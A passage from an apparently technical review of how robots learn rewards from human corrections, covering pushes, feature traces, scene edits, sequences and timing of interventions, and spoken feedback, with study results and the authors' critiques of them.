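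Explained corrections had a significantly higher β̂ than unexplained ones (F(1, 521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). β̂ for unexplained corrections clustered near zero, but these corrections still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from them would have learned something false. β̂ for explained corrections ranged widely, since some people push more accurately than others. The F value implies that whether the robot had the right feature accounts for only about 2% of the variation in β̂. A few very large values can dominate the variation, so this figure may understate how well β̂ separates the two groups, but it suggests that a single push will often be hard to classify.

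In the next study, the robot learned online from twelve people aged 18 to 30, ten of them with technical backgrounds. They corrected an arm that either carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. For each mistake, the robot had the relevant feature in one version of the task and lacked it in another. Every participant used both the ordinary update and the one with situational confidence, in random order and without knowing how either worked. The researchers showed participants the path to teach and, when the robot lacked the feature, also told them to correct any other unwanted changes that appeared. Regret in this study is the distance between the feature counts of the path the robot followed and those of the ideal path.

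| Situational confidence compared with the ordinary update | Robot has the feature | Robot lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower (p = 0.001) |
| Total distance the weights travelled | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Shorter (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with situational confidence (p = 0.0046), but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. That is unsurprising, because ignoring a correction can keep a robot from getting worse but can't make it do what the person asked.

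This is fairly strong evidence that the method prevents harm when a feature is missing. The evidence that it does no harm when the feature is present is weaker, because failing to find a difference among 12 people doesn't show that there is none. The test also favored the method because the recorded corrections involved the same two features, table distance and cup angle, that participants later had to correct. In a kitchen, people would push the robot to correct things its designer never thought to record.

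### A missing feature or a wrong model of the person

A low β̂ means that the push doesn't fit the robot's model, which consists of its features and the assumption that people push efficiently towards what they want. Bobu and colleagues concede that their method can't identify which part is wrong. For example, a person who wants the cup lower but can only reach the arm from the side will have to push at an awkward angle. Although the robot has the right feature, it will discount that push.

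In one such case from their experiments with demonstrations, 12 people guided the arm from a shelf to the table while keeping the cup close to the table. The robot's feature added up the distance from the table along the path, so the best path by that measure drops straight down and then runs just above the tabletop. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which is a more natural movement. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy, and the robot couldn't clearly identify what the person wanted. It found the right weights when it used all 12 demonstrations together.

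The robot also made the opposite error of being confident in a wrong explanation. The researchers asked people to keep the cup away from their body, but the robot had no feature for this. From one starting position, the robot correctly had low confidence in every set of weights. From another, some people's paths happened to avoid a laptop as well, and after one of these demonstrations the robot was highly confident that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other people's paths ignored the laptop, and combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence again.

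Bobu and colleagues suggest that this second error may be the method's biggest limitation. Giving the robot more features makes the error worse, because one of them is then more likely to explain a given push by coincidence. They propose collecting more corrections, and more varied ones, since a wrong explanation is less likely to fit a large and diverse set. But a person may well give up before making enough corrections for the robot to detect that it is missing something.

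### Teaching the missing feature

A robot with low situational confidence can ignore the correction, as in the study, or stop and ask for help. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot stops when β̂ falls below a threshold and asks the person to teach it the missing feature by giving several feature traces. For each trace, the person puts the arm where the feature is strongly present, such as directly above a laptop, and moves it to where the feature is absent, such as a comfortable distance away.

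The method assumes that the feature's value falls all along the trace, so every earlier state should have a higher value than every later one. A trace of 20 states gives 190 such comparisons. A small neural network φ learns from them with a noisy comparison rule,

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))].

This has the same form as the improvement reading of a correction, but it compares single states by one feature instead of whole trajectories by their reward. The network also has to give the starting points of different traces about the same value, and likewise the end points. With ten traces, that adds 90 pairs to the 1,900 ordered ones. By default, people don't have to say how strongly a state expresses the feature, which is hard for them to judge precisely. When it is hard to go all the way from the highest value to the lowest, they can rate the start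 and end of the trace. One of the features the researchers tested needed some of these ratings.

The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and returns to the correction it couldn't explain. It applies the one-at-a-time update, which should change the new feature's weight if the robot learned the feature well from the traces. In the opening example, the person would move the arm away from their body several times, and the robot could then interpret the original push as a request for more distance.

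Bobu and colleagues tried to teach a real seven-joint arm six features, including distance from the table, keeping a cup upright and staying away from a person, especially from the area in front of them. They collected 20 traces for each simple feature and 40 for each of two harder ones, then compared the learned features with the true ones at 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from any trace. All six learned features were much more accurate than an untrained network and improved with more traces. For the hardest feature, which discourages the arm from passing between two objects, the learned version captured only the general shape of the true one.

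They also compared the method with a neural network that learned a reward from whole demonstrations, using three tasks that each had one missing feature. The reward learned with feature traces was closer to the true one at every amount of data tested, and it produced better paths across 100 random pairs of start and goal positions. One likely reason is that the robot must infer from a demonstration both what matters and how much it matters, while a trace concerns a single feature. Traces also pass through places that no good demonstration would visit, such as the space above the laptop.

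The researchers had to choose whether each network would see positions or orientations, because the two were correlated in the data and training on both worked badly. The pandemic also prevented a user study, so the 2020 results don't show how untrained people would teach. A longer version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), adds an online study with a simulated arm. Non-experts taught useful features and found the procedure intuitive. But when the robot learned its whole reward from features these novices had taught, the method's advantage over learning from demonstrations was less clear.

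Feature traces require the person to work out what the robot is missing, because a low β̂ does not identify it. The robot can also ask for traces when nothing is missing. If an awkward push meant to correct height triggers the request, the person may give ten traces to teach a feature that the robot already has.

### Learning a reward without a list of features

A robot can also learn without any features from its designer. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey use a neural network that scores every state, and a trajectory's reward is the sum of its states' scores. In their example, a factory robot has to attach a chair leg. A person can guide it through the task, correct the angle of the leg on the next attempt, and later rank several of the robot's attempts. All three kinds of feedback train the same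 network. If the designer has useful features, the network can take them as extra inputs.

One correction provides very little data for a network with no features, so the robot generates more comparisons itself. It makes slightly altered versions of the person's motion and trains the network to score the person's motion above them.

This assumes more than the improvement reading does. Suppose a person pushes the cup from 60 cm down to 45 cm but would have liked 30 cm. Ranking 45 cm above 60 cm is correct. But if the altered versions include paths at 40 and 50 cm, the network also learns that 45 cm is better than 40 cm, which is false. Ranking a correction above all its neighbours treats it as the best trajectory nearby, so a person who stops short will mislead this robot much as they would mislead one that uses the optimal reading.

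Mehta and Losey train several networks and use the differences between their outputs to measure uncertainty. The robot can then ask the person to rank trajectories chosen to reduce that uncertainty. It finds its next path by constrained optimisation instead of trial and error, which would be slow and possibly unsafe while someone is holding the arm.

In tests with real robot arms and both simulated and real users, the method learned tasks more accurately than earlier methods that combined demonstrations with either corrections or rankings. The gain was largest when the task was new or unexpected, where methods that depend on features chosen by a designer should do worst. Participants in a user study also preferred the method to imitation-learning methods that combine several kinds of feedback.

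A flexible network makes a misunderstanding harder to detect. A robot with one feature can detect that no reward it can represent explains a push, but a network can nearly always fit some reward that does. Differences between the networks may show that the data are too sparse, but if they all learn the same wrong explanation, the robot gets no warning.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A person can't express some preferences by pushing the robot, whatever features it has. If a full cup is too close to a laptop, moving the arm doesn't change the distance between them. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, the person changes virtual objects in the scene instead of moving the arm. These edits can also express preferences about the relation between two objects or a property of one. The person could move the cup away from the laptop, or replace the full cup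 with an empty one.

The paper's method, FERRET, extends feature traces to these edits, so a trace can consist of an object moving while the robot repeats its path. One version of the network takes the position of each object relative to the robot's hand as input. Moving a laptop 10 cm to the left therefore changes the input in the same way as moving the hand 10 cm to the right, and the network can learn from either. Two other versions represent the scene as a graph with links between objects, which lets them use relations such as an open cup standing beside a laptop.

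The researchers compared each learned feature with the true one on three measures: average squared error, how well it picked out the areas to avoid, and whether it ranked positions in the right order. They repeated each test with five random seeds. When the only task was to avoid a laptop, every network eventually learned the feature from movements of the arm, but only the version with relative positions learned it consistently from movements of the laptop. The graph versions marked too wide an area, and the original feature-trace network found only small patches directly above the laptop. Only the relative-position version learned roughly the right preference in the test with a cup beside the laptop.

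Another test required the robot to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The original network learned the same feature for open and closed cups, because its inputs don't include an object's properties. The graph versions had almost no error with the closed cup, which shows that these networks can learn about an object's properties. But the test used movements of the arm, some with an open cup and some with a closed one, so it doesn't show whether scene edits are a good way to teach them.

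None of the tests involved a preference about the distance between two objects, the clearest case of something a push can't show. FERRET also learns only what a feature is, not how much it matters. The researchers suggest that a person could show that by moving the laptop just far enough to make the robot's path acceptable. This would indicate how much extra movement the preference is worth, but they haven't tested the idea.

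## Sequences of corrections and the moment of intervention

Most of the methods so far treat each correction as a separate piece of evidence, as the basic update does. But people often can't fix a motion with one push, and an early push may make sense only together with a later one. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robot arms carrying a full bag of groceries towards the wet side of a table. A person wants the bag on the other side but can push only one arm at a time. Moving the first arm squeezes or stretches the bag, which recovers its shape only when the person moves the second.

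In this invented version, both arms need to move 20 cm to the left. The person's reward falls by 1 for each centimetre of the arms' average distance from their targets, and by 2 for each centimetre that the gap between the arms changes.

| | Average distance (cm) | Change in gap (cm) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's plan | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| After pushing one arm | 10 | 20 | −50 |
| After pushing the other | 0 | 0 | 0 |

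The first push lowers the reward by 30, so even interpreting it as an improvement is wrong. If both weights start at zero and η is 0.1, the all-at-once update sets the weight on distance to −1 and the weight on the change in gap to +2, and the robot infers that the person wants the bag out of shape. The one-at-a-time update would be no better, because in these units the gap changed more than the distance.

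If the robot waited for the second push before replanning, the weight on the gap would return to zero, but if it replanned immediately, it would start pulling the bag further out of shape. The person can reduce this problem by alternating between the arms in 10 cm steps. The reward then goes to −35, −10, −25 and finally 0, but the first and third steps still lower it.

### Judging the whole sequence

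Li and colleagues score all K corrections together. Each push u_k bends the trajectory that the previous push produced, giving a series of trajectories from ξ_1 to ξ_K. For a person with weights θ, the score is

D(θ) = Σ ρ^(K−k) θ·Φ(ξ_k) − λ Σ ‖u_k‖².

The last trajectory has full weight, each earlier one is discounted by a further factor of ρ, and λ sets the penalty on effort. A person can therefore accept a temporarily worse trajectory to reach a better one, but only up to a point. Li and colleagues argue that nobody would crush the groceries to avoid an extra push.

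The robot then finds D*(θ), the highest score that a person with those weights could have reached with the same number of pushes, and approximates the probability of the sequence as exp(D(θ) − D*(θ)). The next table shows how far the two pushes fall short of the best possible score under three readings, where zero is a perfect fit. The calculation leaves out effort, sets ρ to 0.5 and limits each push to 20 cm.

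| The person's attitude to a misshapen bag | Each push separately | Final trajectory only | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes it (−2 per cm) | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Doesn't care (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Likes it (+2 per cm) | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Interpreted separately, the two pushes suggest that the person doesn't care about the bag, because somebody who did would have been better off not making the first one. Interpreting them together removes that false evidence, but it doesn't show that the person dislikes a misshapen bag, since somebody who didn't care could have made the same two pushes.

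If ρ were above two thirds, the model would predict that a person who cares about the bag lets it go to the wet side, because the penalty for the temporary stretching would be too large.

Judging only the final trajectory works equally well in this example, but the robot can't learn until the corrections are over. This approach also works badly when people can't fix everything. On a real path, the bag may have the right shape along one stretch and the right distance from obstacles along another, so the final trajectory never shows both together.

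Finding D*(θ) is slow because the robot has to search over the timing of the pushes as well as the pushes themselves. Li and colleagues sample the times at random, optimise the pushes for each sample, and store the results for a set of candidate weights before the person touches the robot. The robot can then update its beliefs during the task, but only about those candidate weights.

### Tests with browser robots and a grocery bag

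In a remote experiment, 15 people used arrow keys to redirect simulated robots that were heading for the wrong place. With one robot, learning from the final trajectory was about as accurate as learning from the sequence of corrections, because people could correct the path almost perfectly. With two robots that had to keep a fixed distance apart, learning from the final trajectory became much less accurate. Learning from the sequence did best overall.

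Nine people then corrected two real robot arms carrying a grocery bag, five times each. The robot had to identify the right weights from three candidates. Over the 45 attempts, it succeeded 82% of the time using the sequence of corrections, 53% using the final trajectory, and 31% treating each push separately, which is no better than guessing. When it treated the pushes separately, the right weights sometimes started out as the most likely but lost their lead as more corrections came in.

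This is good evidence that a robot can make serious mistakes by treating linked pushes as independent. The evidence for the sequence model is narrower, because the robot had only three candidates and the researchers picked a task that nobody could correct with a single push. They also told participants which features mattered and showed them the desired trajectory.

### What people's silence says about the robot

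Somebody who watches a robot for ten seconds before pushing it has also given some evidence about those ten seconds. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision to step in as well as the correction itself. The person compares their own next action with what they expect the robot to do, and intervenes if theirs is sufficiently better:

P(intervene) = N(Q(s, a_h) − Q̂(s) − c).

Here Q(s, a_h) is the long-run value of the person's action a_h in state s, and Q̂(s) is the average value of the actions the person expects from the robot. c is the cost of intervening, and N(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

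Korkmaz and Bıyık describe a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. Suppose intervening is worth 3 if the jar is glass and 1 if it is plastic, and c is 2. The person then intervenes 84% of the time for glass and 16% for plastic. The person is about five times as likely to do nothing if the jar is plastic, so the robot can learn from inaction too. If intervening is difficult, c is high and the robot learns much less from inaction.

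MILE trains one neural network to act and another to represent what the person expects of the robot. It still treats the person as a noisy expert whose actions are close to the best available. In one test, a real robot arm had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. It started with a policy that couldn't do the task and reached 80% success after four rounds of three corrected runs each, while the imitation methods in the comparison improved little. In a study with ten people, who intervened about 30 to 40% of the time, the model predicted interventions better than either a standard neural network or a rule that always predicted no intervention.

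Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model considers only the current state, whereas people may wait to see whether a robot recovers. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026) reports evidence of such waiting from 24 runs by eight people supervising a simulated robot. A reference policy trained for each task estimated the value of every state and action. By these estimates, the robot's actions were about as good when people took over as when they didn't, but interventions tended to follow a period in which the value of the robot's state had levelled off or fallen.

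The corrections in these runs were worse than both the reference policy's actions and human demonstrations, which is evidence against treating corrections as optimal. They also didn't consistently raise the value of the robot's situation, which is a problem for treating them as improvements, too. This is possibly because the person and the robot were pursuing different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A correction can then make sense within the person's plan and still look poor according to the reference policy.

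Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use corrections as suggestions about what to try. Their robot gets a bonus for steps a person took, and a separate value estimate keeps that bonus from also rewarding the behaviour that made the person step in.

### Inferring the goal from the timing

If somebody stops a robot that is heading smoothly for the blue hole, blue probably isn't the goal. In the study of block placement mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues use their model of intervention timing in this way. For each possible goal g, the model estimates how likely the person would be to step in at the observed time t_c, given the robot's planned motion ξ. If all goals are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

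P(g | t_c, ξ) ∝ P(t_c | g, ξ).

For a second estimate, a small network uses where the person grips the robot and which way they first move it to predict where they will let go. The robot then compares this point's distance from the goal with the distance at which people usually let go. Wang and colleagues combine the two estimates by raising the timing probability to the power 0.8 and the location probability to the power 0.2, then multiplying the results.

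The combined timing and location estimate located the goal significantly better than either estimate alone when only corrections from the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the planned motion were included. When corrections from the last tenth were added, it did worse than location alone. Timing also gave no advantage once the person had let go of the gripper, because people usually released it very close to the goal.

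The timing of a correction is therefore most useful for helping a robot respond before the correction is finished, but people in this experiment seldom intervened early enough for this. Only 876 of the roughly 3,600 corrections came in the first 90% of the planned motion.

### Comparisons from before the correction

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* uses those 876 corrections from 120 people. The researchers rank the corrected motion above the planned one, and also extract comparisons from the robot's motion before the person intervened. They test two hypotheses about how the person's opinion of the robot changes.

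Under the falling-value hypothesis, the motion looks a little worse at every step until the person intervenes. Five steps give four comparisons between neighbouring steps, or ten if the robot compares every pair. Under the peak-then-drop hypothesis, the motion looks better up to some moment and worse afterwards, as when an arm approaches the board correctly and then veers towards the wrong hole. The data don't include the moment of the peak, so the method alternates between guessing it and refitting the value function.

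These comparisons can help locate the goal even though they include no part of the correction. The features describe the motion relative to a candidate goal, such as how directly the robot is heading toward it. The robot can therefore look for the goal that makes its motion before the intervention best match the hypothesis.

The table lists the two goal errors given earlier alongside the results for the new comparisons, all with a neural-network value function. Goal error is the divergence between the inferred and target goals, and forecasting error is the average error in predicting how long the person would wait before intervening. Lower is better for both.

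| Comparisons used for training | Goal error | Forecasting error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected over planned, whole trajectory | 0.703 | 1.12 |
| Corrected over planned, 30 points | 0.073 | 1.18 |
| Falling value, neighbours | 0.159 | 0.94 |
| Falling value, every pair | 0.216 | 1.14 |
| Peak then drop, neighbours | 0.239 | 1.11 |
| Peak then drop, every pair | 0.500 | 1.20 |

The correction is most useful for finding the goal, and the motion before it is best for predicting when the person will step in. The simpler falling-value hypothesis did better than peak-then-drop on both tests. Comparing only neighbouring steps also worked better than comparing every pair of steps, so the timing of a correction may be more informative about small, local changes than about the whole motion before it.

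The researchers then combined the 30-point comparisons with the falling-value ones, using a separate value function for each. Their main baseline was a version of MILE adapted to learn values instead of a policy. The combination had significantly lower error than this baseline on both tests (p < 0.001), but it wasn't significantly better than the best single method on either. When the researchers tested each method on people whose corrections it hadn't seen in training, the MILE-based baseline became significantly worse at finding the goal, while the combination's performance didn't change significantly on either test.

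To check that the order of events mattered, the researchers shuffled each sequence of values before forecasting. Errors rose significantly for five of the six methods in the final comparison, all except the one trained only on the 30-point comparisons. This shows that the order carries information, but not that people's opinion of the robot falls as the hypothesis describes. A function trained to fall until the intervention works rather like a countdown, and the comparison included no method that forecast from elapsed time alone. Every test run also ended in a correction, so the forecasts concern when a person will step in, not whether they will.

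The study gives moderate support to learning without assuming that corrections are optimal. Comparisons were enough to locate the goal, and the combination beat the MILE-based baseline, which assumes that corrections are nearly optimal. But that baseline also models what the person expects of the robot, so the optimality assumption may not explain its worse results. The task was also easy for methods that treat corrections as optimal, since most people moved the gripper almost all the way to the goal. A harder test would use corrections that stop halfway.

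*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) applies the intervention to later states instead of earlier ones. It predicts the states the robot would have reached without help, and assumes that the person's action would have been better than the robot's in each of the next L states. One intervention then gives L comparisons. The person chose the action for the current state, though, so the assumption becomes riskier as L grows. A push to the left that avoids an obstacle now may be wrong once the robot has passed it.

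### People correct a competent robot sooner

All these models depend on an assumption about how bad the robot's behaviour has to get before a person intervenes. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that this threshold depends on how well the robot usually performs. In the study, 60 people each supervised a robot arm through 64 block placements. For half the participants, 75% of the robot's plans would have succeeded without help, and for the other half only 25%. The arm moved efficiently, exaggerated its motion to make its goal clear early ("legible" motion), or started towards the wrong place. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them, but the researchers had fixed its plans in advance.

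People corrected the competent robot earlier and for smaller deviations than the incompetent one, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and correct it later. With legible motion, people stepped in when 16% of the path remained, compared with 4% for the incompetent robot. With efficient motion, the figures were 14% and 5%. The researchers report no such difference for motion that started towards the wrong place. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

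People also corrected 9.8% of the competent robot's runs that would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% of the incompetent robot's. Wang and colleagues report that people failed to correct 11.3% of the incompetent robot's failures and 2.8% of the competent robot's.

The figures for missed corrections don't match the study's counts. Without correction, the incompetent robot would have failed in about 1,440 runs and succeeded in 480. The reported rates imply about 1,290 corrections, but the paper lists 1,411. If the paper swapped the two missed-correction rates, the expected number is 1,409, and the total for the competent robot also fits better. People may therefore have missed the competent robot's failures more often than the incompetent robot's, as the researchers originally predicted. This doesn't affect the results on timing or unnecessary corrections.

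The study also tested the assumption behind the effort penalty λ, that people trade precision against effort. Corrections that took more effort were slightly more precise, but the correlations ranged only from 0.01 to 0.18, which is weak support for a term that appears in many models of corrections.

A correction reflects a person's judgement of the robot's current behaviour, and these results suggest that people's standards depend on how competent the robot is. Somebody might let a clumsy robot carry a cup 15 cm too high but stop a reliable one at 5 cm. If people start stepping in sooner as a robot improves, the robot shouldn't treat this as evidence that it has got worse. Some corrections of a good robot may not be improvements, because the original plan would have worked. However, each participant saw only one level of competence, so the study doesn't show how a person's standard changes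 while a robot learns.

Wang and colleagues recommend giving less weight to the motion before a correction when the robot is incompetent, since people let such a robot go on making mistakes. The falling-value comparisons use exactly that motion, which is a reason for caution about them. The temporal-preferences study doesn't report separate results for competent and incompetent robots. It also leaves out corrections from the last tenth of the planned motion, which is when people usually corrected the incompetent robot, so its results may apply mainly to robots that people already expect to do well.

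## Spoken corrections

A person can also correct a robot by telling it what to change. The word "lower" specifies the feature and the direction, but not how far to go. Pushing the cup down shows the robot how far, but the person may also tip the cup, and the robot then has to work out which change they meant.

With the cup at 60 cm, "lower" implies only that the preferred height h* is below 60 cm. Reading a push to 45 cm as an improvement gives a tighter limit of 52.5 cm, but that limit is wrong if the person prefers 55 cm and pushes the cup too far. "Lower" would still be correct in that case, because it doesn't depend on how precisely the person moves the cup.

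"A bit lower" also hints at the amount. If the designer decides that "a bit" means at most 10 cm, h* is between 50 and 60 cm. But the person may be asking for only a first step, and then the lower limit of 50 cm is wrong for the same reason that it's wrong to treat a first push as the best one.

"Not like that" doesn't specify a feature or a direction. In the example with three paths, suppose the arm is following the middle one, which is best for height weights between −1 and −3. "Lower" would leave only weights below −3, while "not like that" would rule out the middle range and leave the weights on both sides. The person may also be objecting to something other than height.

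The meaning of "stop" depends on what the robot is doing. If the arm is heading for a laptop, "stop" means that standing still is better than carrying on. If the arm is moving down because the person has just said "lower", "stop" means that the cup has probably reached the right height. The robot can then infer from the two words together how far to lower the cup, which it couldn't infer from either alone. The person's reaction time limits the accuracy of this estimate. If they take half a second to say "stop", a cup descending at 10 cm a second ends up 5 cm too low.

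The robot also has to work out what "it" or "there" refers to in a spoken correction, and whether "slower" applies only around this corner or from now on.

### Words as a direction of improvement

Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, turn a sentence into a direction in which the trajectory should change, then use that direction to update a reward. They first collect pairs of trajectories, ξ_A and ξ_B, with a sentence describing how ξ_B differs from ξ_A, such as "move faster" if ξ_B is faster. These sentences don't indicate which trajectory anyone prefers.

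Two neural networks learn from these examples. One turns a trajectory into a vector φ, and the other turns a sentence into a vector ψ. Training reduces

−log sigmoid(ψ · (φ(ξ_B) − φ(ξ_A))),

which makes the sentence's vector point the same way as the change from one trajectory to the other. On new examples, the two pointed broadly the same way 84.9% of the time in one simulated environment and 82.9% in another.

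The robot can then learn what a particular person wants:

1. It shows the person one trajectory, with vector φ.
2. The person responds with a sentence such as "move farther from the stove", with vector ψ.
3. The robot takes φ + ψ as the vector of an imaginary, improved trajectory.
4. It trains a reward network r to score the imaginary trajectory above the real one, using P(better) = exp r(φ + ψ) / [exp r(φ + ψ) + exp r(φ)].

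This is the improvement reading with a sentence in place of a push.

Yang and colleagues also reason that the person could have said anything, so what they said probably helps more than the alternatives. They therefore train the network to score φ + ψ above the points that other sentences would have produced. Jeon and colleagues similarly treat a push as the best of the available pushes. In simulation, using both kinds of comparison worked better than using either alone.

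The second kind can mislead the robot about the person's priorities. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of closeness to the table and uprightness, and every sentence changes one feature by the same amount. "Lower" then implies that the weight on closeness is positive and larger than the weight on uprightness. But someone who cares more about spills might still say "lower" because the cup is nearly upright and much too high. A reward network can learn that lowering the cup matters more when the cup is high, but it needs feedback at several heights.

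The method also loses most of the information about how large a change the speaker wants. Training keeps every sentence's vector close to length 1, so "a bit farther" and "much farther" move the imaginary trajectory about the same distance. To identify the object a sentence names, the robot depends on having seen that object in its training data. The method always treats a correction as permanent, because each sentence changes the reward for whole trajectories.

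The researchers tried a version without a reward, in which the robot switched to whichever stored trajectory best matched the latest sentence. Its behaviour improved but didn't reach the best available. At each step the robot ignored the person's earlier sentences, so it could loop between good trajectories.

Ten people then taught a real robot arm to take a spoon off a wall without passing over a pan. Each person typed 20 sentences and, separately, chose the trajectory they preferred from 20 pairs. Over the session, they rated the behaviour learned from sentences higher (p < 0.05). Each sentence took 11.3% less time than a comparison, including typing, but eight people found comparisons convenient and only six found sentences convenient. This is decent evidence that a sentence gives a robot more information than a choice between two options. Nobody in the study pushed the arm, so it doesn't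 show whether people teach better with words or by hand.

### Changing the plan or the controls at once

*Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method that changes the robot's plan immediately. The robot's planner minimises a cost, or negative reward. A neural network takes an overhead image, the arm's position and the person's sentence. It produces a map that gives every position a cost, a similar map for speed, and a mask that marks where the costs apply. The planner adds these costs to its own and replans.

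The mask also determines where and for how long a correction applies. For "stay away from the bottle" or "go slower", the mask covers the whole scene, and the robot applies the new cost from then on. For "go to the left of the bottle", it covers only a path to that spot. The robot suspends its original goal, follows the path, and resumes the goal when it arrives. These defaults are sensible, but a user cannot tell the arm to slow down only while it passes a glass.

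Neither kind of sentence fits either reading exactly. When a person tells the arm to "stay away" from an object, the cost keeps falling with distance, so the sentence gives only a direction, and the designer's scaling determines how far the arm moves. For sentences about a path, the network learns from complete demonstrations and treats the demonstrated route as the one to follow, which is closer to the optimal reading.

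In simulation, the planner got stuck on 6.4% of problems. One sentence got the robot to its goal in 81% of these cases and two sentences in 93%, which raised overall success from 94% to 98% and then 99%. The robot already had the right goal but couldn't find a way to it, so the sentences were hints for the planner, not evidence about what the person preferred. The researchers counted any route that reached the goal as a success.

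The robot had more trouble with corrections that referred to objects. When it had to work out its goal from words alone, on problems the planner could solve, it always followed simple directions and changes of speed, and it followed "stay away" 95% of the time. Its success rate fell to 45% for "left of" an object and 20% for "behind" one. If the scene held two objects of the same kind, the network produced a path to each. On a real arm, it succeeded with 17 of 20 new phrasings but only 4 of 10 new objects.

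In *No, to the Right*, Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023) let the person set the size of a correction by hand, so the system doesn't have to interpret it from words. The person steers the arm with a two-axis joystick, but the arm's gripper can move and turn in six ways. A network uses the latest sentence, the arm's state and the positions of the objects to determine which movement each axis produces. After "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", the joystick moves the gripper towards the book and then the shelf. If the book arrives at an angle, the person can say "tilt down a little bit", and the joystick then tilts the gripper.

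The person lets go when the tilt looks right, so the robot doesn't need to know how much "a little bit" is. It also infers nothing about the person's objective, so it doesn't need to treat the result as better or best. But the person has to give the same correction next time.

Here the person decides how long a correction lasts. Each new correction goes on top of a stack, and pressing a button removes it and restores the previous controls. To work out what a correction refers to, the system first uses a language model, GPT-3, to classify whether the sentence depends on the scene. "Towards the blue marker" does, but "tilt down" doesn't, so for "tilt down" the network ignores the objects and can learn the phrase from a single example. The network processes only the latest sentence, so it can't interpret "undo that" or "no, the other way". Some participants also meant "rotate" or "tilt" from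 their own point of view, and others from the robot's.

The study had 12 students do desk tasks such as throwing away paper and shelving a book. With spoken corrections, they were significantly more successful at grasping the object, moving it and finishing the task than with the same kind of control without corrections, or with a robot that imitated demonstrations by itself (p < 0.05). They also preferred the system with corrections on six of seven questions. But some participants soon abandoned the control that came with the original instruction and did most of the task through corrections, moving the robot along one axis at a time, so speech served to switch between control modes and the robot contributed little.

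### Words as training labels

In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) wanted a robot that would need fewer corrections over time. They split its control between two neural networks. Every four seconds, the instructor network turns the camera images into a short instruction, such as "pick up the sponge". The movement network turns that instruction and the current images into joint movements.

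A correction then goes through four steps:

1. The person says "stop", which interrupts the robot.
2. They give an instruction, such as "move a bit to the left", which replaces the instructor network's own.
3. The movement network carries it out, and the system stores the instruction with the images, including those from the two seconds before the interruption.
4. Later, the researchers train the instructor network to produce the person's words in similar scenes, and leave the movement network unchanged.

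Step 4 is behaviour cloning with words in place of movements, so it formally treats what the person said as the best thing to say. In practice, this does less harm than copying a corrected position. When the person pushed the cup down to 45 cm and then to 35 cm, the two heights conflicted as labels, but the spoken labels, "lower" at 60 cm and "lower" at 45 cm, would agree. A direction can be a correct label even when the person stops before reaching the best height, though the robot still has to learn from other examples when to stop going lower.

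Operators without a background in robotics gave the corrections for a two-armed robot on three long tasks. The table shows how many percentage points the corrections added to the success rate at different stages of each task. Each evaluation used 20 trials.

| Task | With live corrections | Alone, after training on them |
|---|---|---|
| Packing three objects into a bag | 25–50 | 20–45 |
| Preparing trail mix | 30–45 | 15–20 |
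| Cleaning a plate | 15–25 | 15–25 |

Much of the benefit remained after the person stopped helping. Before this training, the instructor network rarely produced corrections, even though its original data included some. Afterwards, it produced instructions to open the gripper wider before trying again, or to wiggle an object that had caught on the bag.

The robot was far from perfect even when a person gave the instructions, because the movement network couldn't always carry them out. Shi and colleagues conclude that further gains must come from improving that network. A correction like "Not like that" would be useless in this system because it doesn't correspond to any movement the robot could have learned.

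The movement network receives only the current images and the current instruction, so it lacks the earlier words that would explain "the other way". A correction is temporary when the person gives it, but after training the robot applies it in every similar scene. That is desirable for "open the gripper wider", but it may be wrong for "I want more M&M's in my trail mix bag", one of the paper's examples of what a user might say, because the next person may not like them.

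The researchers used corrections differently when they recorded the original training data. Operators narrated what they were doing and pressed one foot pedal for an instruction and another for a correction. The researchers then discarded the motion just before each correction because it was probably a mistake.

### One sentence to a large robot policy

More recent work concerns vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movement. In principle, a person can correct such a robot by changing the instruction. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking for a different object that was in plain view. Every policy still mostly picked up the object it usually picked up in that scene. The wording affected the networks' intermediate predictions but seems to have had little influence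 on the final movement. A spoken correction such as "No, the other cup" may therefore fail even when it changes those predictions.

*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) examined which failures a spoken correction could repair without retraining the policy. The researchers ran two models on 90 simulated tasks and sorted the 133 failing combinations of model and instruction by what went wrong. The robot misunderstood a phrase such as "the middle bowl" in about half of them and picked the wrong object in just under a quarter. In a similar share, it reached the right target but moved too far, not far enough, or with the wrong force. In the rest, it gave up after the first step of a longer task.

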